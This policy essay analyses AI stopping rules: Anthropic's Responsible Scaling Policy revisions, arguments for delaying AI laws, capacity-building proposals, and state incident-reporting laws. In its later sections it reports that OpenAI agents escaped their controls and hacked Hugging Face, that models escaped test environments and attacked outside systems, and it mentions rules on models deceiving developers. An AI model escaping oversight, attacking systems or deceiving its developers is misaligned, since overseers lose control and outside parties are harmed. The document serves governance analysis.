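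Anthropic wrote its own stopping rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. The company would pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, broadened this exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, a condition that is easy to meet in a race.

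The rule did have some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had reached the relevant threshold. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better methods for blocking dangerous requests. But adding a filter costs a company much less than stopping development.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the old policy and dropped its promise to pause. The company had never announced a pause under that policy.

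Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected the thresholds to be clear, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and it thought no company could meet some of the later security requirements alone.

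Its main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund also worried that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

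Williams and Freund still came to see the new policy more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. The new policy also requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, but the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

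Anthropic's argument about competition may be correct. If so, it is also a reason to doubt any single company's promise to stop. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

### A threshold that changed before the company met it

One of the thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised that when it reached that threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February policy replaced the threshold with a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and changed the promise to explain into a recommendation for the whole industry.

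By July, the wording had changed again. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, and AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. The second is if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

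Including expected progress makes sense because the evidence arrives late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. He traces how Anthropic's warning to investors changed. On October 26, the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

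It was hard to tell exactly when this happened. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Outsiders can't check the later judgment, because forecasts for future models were among the material redacted from METR's wider assessment.

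Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, it plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and search them for suspicious behavior, work on stronger security, test its models' alignment more systematically, and have outsiders review its risk reports. These measures could reduce the danger, but they differ from what Anthropic originally promised to do if its safeguards were inadequate.

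The policy does contain a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The company must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since competitors keep their best models secret, clear evidence of a lead may be rare.

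Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's stock market filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone.

The pause shows that a company can use an option without a binding promise, even when stopping is expensive. Anthropic was preparing to sell new shares worth about 60 billion dollars at the prices in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, and much of the danger may come from those activities. A company that stops at its own discretion is also free to resume. On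 December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

### What makes a stopping rule usable

The value of the test at the start of this section depends on whether the developer acts on the result. Suppose that stopping loses 1 unit of benefits and that continuing with a dangerous model does 10 units of harm. With a 10 percent chance of danger, always continuing and always stopping both have an expected loss of 1. If the developer stops only after an alarm, the expected loss falls to 0.37, with 0.17 from stopping and 0.20 from dangers the test misses.

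The test therefore saves 0.63, but only if the developer acts on every alarm. If the developer ignores half the alarms, the saving halves, and if it ignores all of them, the test saves nothing. The developer will usually have an excuse for ignoring an alarm, since 53 percent of alarms in this example are false.

A rule that fixes the measure in advance leaves less room for excuses, but it has to specify what happens when the measurement is unclear, such as a result of 1.97 when the threshold is 2. In its 2025 decision on biological weapons, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. A rule for pausing could work the same way, although it would cause more unnecessary pauses.

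McGrath and colleagues are right that people will learn things that should change the measure. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and some of the changes may have been improvements. But a developer could also revise a threshold because its models are about to reach it. One way to limit this risk while still allowing learning is to apply any looser threshold only to later models, after someone outside the company has approved it.

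Someone other than the developer also needs to judge whether it has reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision about risk reports and the plans that depend on them. The board and an independent trust must also approve a report if the company's case relies heavily on risks other developers already create. Outside reviewers may criticize the decision publicly but can't overrule it. NIH had a similar conflict of interest when it granted exemptions for research it was funding.

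Finally, a company must expect to lose more by ignoring the rule than by obeying it. After an alarm in the example, continuing causes expected harm of 4.7, while stopping causes a loss of 1. But a company that bears the whole loss from stopping and only a tenth of the harm expects to lose just 0.47 by continuing. It will continue unless it also faces a penalty of more than 0.53. If it bore more than about 21 percent of the harm, it would stop without a penalty.

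The main penalty Anthropic faced for abandoning its promise was damage to its reputation, which did not prevent the change. The gain-of-function pause had a stronger sanction, because laboratories that ignored it risked losing their federal funding. AI companies that raise their money from investors and customers don't depend on public funding, so a government would need another way to make them stop, such as fines or the power to block a release.

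## Delaying laws while building the capacity to act

Legislators face much the same choice as developers. A law can be as hard to undo as a release, and some opponents of early AI legislation use the economics of real options to argue for delay. Their argument depends on legislators knowing more after the delay than before it.

### The case for waiting to legislate

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option". They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they learn more. A new rule therefore has to bring enough benefit to make up for the lost flexibility.

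Rinehart thinks a widening gap between technology and the law is often a reason to delay new laws, because a rushed rule may address the wrong problem. He adds that AI is still subject to existing law in the meantime. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it, and regulators can also use their powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

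ICLE gives two further reasons to delay laws. Early rules tend to forbid useful things while missing harmful ones, which economists call targeting errors. Early rules also tend to last, because no market removes a bad rule the way it removes a product that customers dislike.

SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and its governor vetoed, shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another bill to change the cutoff.

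ICLE's preferred precedent is a 2004 American law on commercial human spaceflight. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting safety rules for passengers unless a serious incident occurred. The FAA still licensed launches and could investigate accidents, and operators had to disclose their safety records. ICLE credits this arrangement with helping a new industry grow while the FAA collected the flight data it needed to write good rules.

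The FAA could learn during this delay because it oversaw every launch. The passengers had also agreed to the risk. An AI developer needs no comparable license, and its system may harm people who never used it. The precedent also shows that a learning period can outlast its purpose. ICLE gives 2023 as the end of the ban and thinks the FAA now has enough data, but in 2024 Congress extended the ban to 2028.

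Rinehart concedes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But someone has to look for the danger, and finding it helps only if there is still time to act. His essay is therefore a better argument against detailed rules than against laws that help governments detect danger.

### What a government learns while it waits

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they act too late.

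Waiting alone does little to resolve this, because much of what a government learns depends on what it does to find out. It learns from reporting duties, testing access and expert staff, and from whatever companies and journalists choose to publish.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to need a strict law. If it is, passing the law now prevents harm worth 6. If it isn't, the law destroys benefits worth 3 and nobody manages to repeal it. Passing the law now is worth

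0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

If the legislature waits, it has a chance *d* of discovering the danger, if there is one. By then people will depend on AI more, so a late law prevents harm worth only 4. If the legislature discovers nothing, it passes no law. Waiting is worth

0.4 × *d* × 4 = 1.6*d*.

Waiting is better only if *d* is more than 0.375. A legislature that collects no information has a *d* of zero, so it gains nothing by waiting. The longer a government waits, the better its information needs to be, because people may come to depend on AI so heavily that a late law prevents less harm. If the late law prevents harm worth only 2, *d* has to be above 0.75.

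The case for waiting also weakens if an early law is easy to undo. ICLE sensibly recommends that AI rules expire automatically unless lawmakers renew them, but automatic expiry would reduce the lasting loss from a mistaken law, which was ICLE's reason for delay. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They still think policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential.

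A ban on regulation can also be hard to undo. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design, develop and train AI models, while leaving general consumer protection in place. The override would probably remove some of the main laws that now produce evidence about advanced AI. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should first decide on a federal approach and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. Congress passed 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban soon or to fill the gap with a law of its own. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which would originally have lasted ten years.

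### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, both lawyers, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality".

The case for delaying AI laws while building the capacity to act starts from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that transformative AI, with effects at least as great as those of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and the fourth is that governments will take years to build the capacity to provide it.

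The last assumption makes preparation urgent. If a government needs three years to hire experts and set up secure testing, and the danger appears in two, it will not be able to act when it needs to. A government that could do this in a month would have little reason to start early.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would produce information. Companies would publish what they safely can and report more sensitive findings to a government office, and auditors would check both. Employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves. Winter and Bullock note that the UK's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

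Other measures help governments act on the information. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency, better protection for model weights, and legal definitions that an agency can update. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

### How much capacity is worth buying

Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments should put into these preparations. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify the resources a thousand times over.

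A measure with a 5 percent chance of success breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost, and repays its cost a thousand times over if success is worth 20,000 times its cost. For a program costing 100 million dollars, those values are 2 billion and 2 trillion dollars, which are both believable if the program might prevent a catastrophe. For a program costing 100 billion dollars, they are 2 trillion and 2,000 trillion, and the second is more than the world economy produces in a decade. So a high chance of waste is a weak objection to modest spending, but this reasoning doesn't justify spending almost any amount.

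It also overlooks diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a government will face a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars, and that spending *x* billion on capacity gives it a chance of 1 − exp(−*x*/10) of preventing the loss. The first 10 billion buys a 63 percent chance of success, and the next 10 billion adds only 23 percentage points. The expected benefit, in billions of dollars, is

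50 × (1 − exp(−*x*/10)).

The best budget is about 16 billion dollars. Beyond that, each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. If the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much, the best budget rises to about 62 billion, which is less than four times as large. Enormous stakes justify spending far more than governments do now, but governments still need to consider what the next dollar would achieve, since the same money might do more good if it paid for safety research.

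Political capital is scarcer than money. A legislator who uses it on a reporting law may have less left for a stricter one. Experts are scarce too, and some of those a government hires would otherwise have worked on safety at a company or nonprofit.

The example also assumes that the government will use its capacity when the time comes. If there is only an even chance of that, the best budget falls from 16 billion dollars to 9 billion. If the chance is one in five or less, the government should spend nothing. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Rules that take effect on a stated condition would help if they meet the requirements for a usable stopping rule, such as an outside judge and a penalty for ignoring the rule.

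A government might also use its capacity when it shouldn't. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and finding that they start to imagine nails. At the best budget in the example, capacity is worth about 24 billion dollars after costs. That gain would disappear if having the capacity made the government 5 percentage points more likely to pass a needless law that costs society 500 billion dollars.

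Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only gather information, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a government could use against its political enemies. They also argue that an unprepared government may react more harshly because it knows less. The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models gives this argument some support, since the US government acted before it had finished its framework for testing models.

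### What reporting costs companies

Winter and Bullock call the burden on companies negligible. Their main example is a proposed rule from the Biden administration, under which about five companies would have told the Commerce Department about their safety tests and their protection of model weights. They describe the total burden as roughly one email per company every few months.

That leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the idea but asked for changes to what they would report and how often, which suggests they expected it to take some effort. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more demanding. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered one question and took eleven weeks.

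Even so, the financial cost is probably small for companies of this size. ICLE cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost American firms more than a trillion dollars over a decade, but those laws affect many businesses, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI. The larger burden may be on safety researchers' time. If the people who study a model's dangers also have to write the reports about them, they will lose some research time.

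Government testing can also do harm, as the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 did. That isn't a good reason to stop testing, but it means testing has downsides beyond the costs that Winter and Bullock describe as "measurable in taxpayer dollars".

### The precautionary objection

Some people think this approach gets the order wrong. They would prohibit developing powerful AI until companies can prove it is safe, because they think even a small chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit.

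Winter and Bullock reply that such a strict rule ignores the harm regulation can do. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the total risk, because authoritarian states would probably continue their research. They also think AI's benefits could be as great as its dangers, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They point out that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

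The reply about rivals is the strongest, although its strength depends on how far behind those rivals are and whether they would agree to stop too. The point about benefits is weaker, because only the wars and pandemics that AI would prevent during the delay count against waiting. Similarly, in Fisher and Hanemann's model of land development, a gain that the planner can still collect later is no reason to start now. The record of past technologies is also poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that caused it.

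Finally, Winter and Bullock make the political argument that a treaty against advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one should support capacity-building in the meantime. Bullock adds that, from a precautionary point of view, his approach does not go far enough but is still better than the status quo.

That is right unless a mild law replaces a strict one. California is the best test so far. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In September 2026, he revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The mild law evidently didn't prevent a move towards stricter rules, though that move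 came only after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### What the new laws reveal, and when

The table compares the main laws and frameworks as sources of information, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | What it produces | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, reports of critical incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees frameworks and model reports, and the state sees the rest | Since January 2026, with anonymized incident summaries from 2027 |
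| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees frameworks and model reports, and the state sees incident reports | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, annual independent audits | The state, the auditors and, in part, the public | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Technical records, monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Mainly regulators | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
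| US federal framework | Access to models up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | Since 2026, if companies agree |

SB 53 was designed to ease the evidence dilemma. It lets companies choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose these, and gives the state some means of checking. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones, so even some opponents of heavy regulation accept this kind of law.

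The law's weakness is its narrow definition of an incident. Goodwin (2025) explains that a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a theft of model weights only if it causes death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

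Counting only injuries is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are more common than disasters and can be learned from with less harm. If one escape in 50 injures someone, a state that counts only injuries will get its first report, on average, at the 50th escape. By November 2026, models had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems in dozens of incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

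The other gap is verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do but doesn't establish whether they do it. California has since passed two laws to address this, one on independent organizations that assess AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors. On November 18, a state report recommended mandatory testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, and powers to shut down dangerous models and cap the use of AI in designing its successors. None of these recommendations is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

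New York will receive reports sooner after an incident, but the main gap remains. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes a definition that also ties loss of control to death or injury. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a fixed cutoff that could become outdated, as SB 1047's did. The state has at least begun to build the capacity to act. A new office opened registration for developers on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

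Both states keep incident reports out of public records. That may make companies more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from learning from the reports. California may pass its reports to the federal government and the state legislature. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

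AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York because all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can find problems that companies have missed or left out, so the Illinois law may become the best source of information of the three. But the audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured, it will grow about 32-fold in that time.

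The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules reduces what it can learn in the meantime. The rules apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed more time partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Waiting will give companies clearer instructions, but it also postpones the records and incident reports that would show how these systems affect people. Meanwhile, AI will become more established in offices and schools, where it may be hard to remove. The EU collects information about the most capable general-purpose models under a separate code of practice, so it is better placed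 to learn about catastrophic risks than about everyday ones.

The US federal framework is the only measure in the table that routinely gives a government access to models before release. It could therefore reveal dangers before the public is exposed to them, which incident reports can't do. But companies take part voluntarily, and the executive order behind the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government has still pressured companies in other ways, as the June withdrawal showed.

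The administration finished the framework in August and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read it are mainly large ones. Federal officials may be learning a great deal from the tests, but Congress and the states can't easily confirm this or use the results to write better laws. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the secrecy could also cut off testers abroad, including the better-funded British institute.
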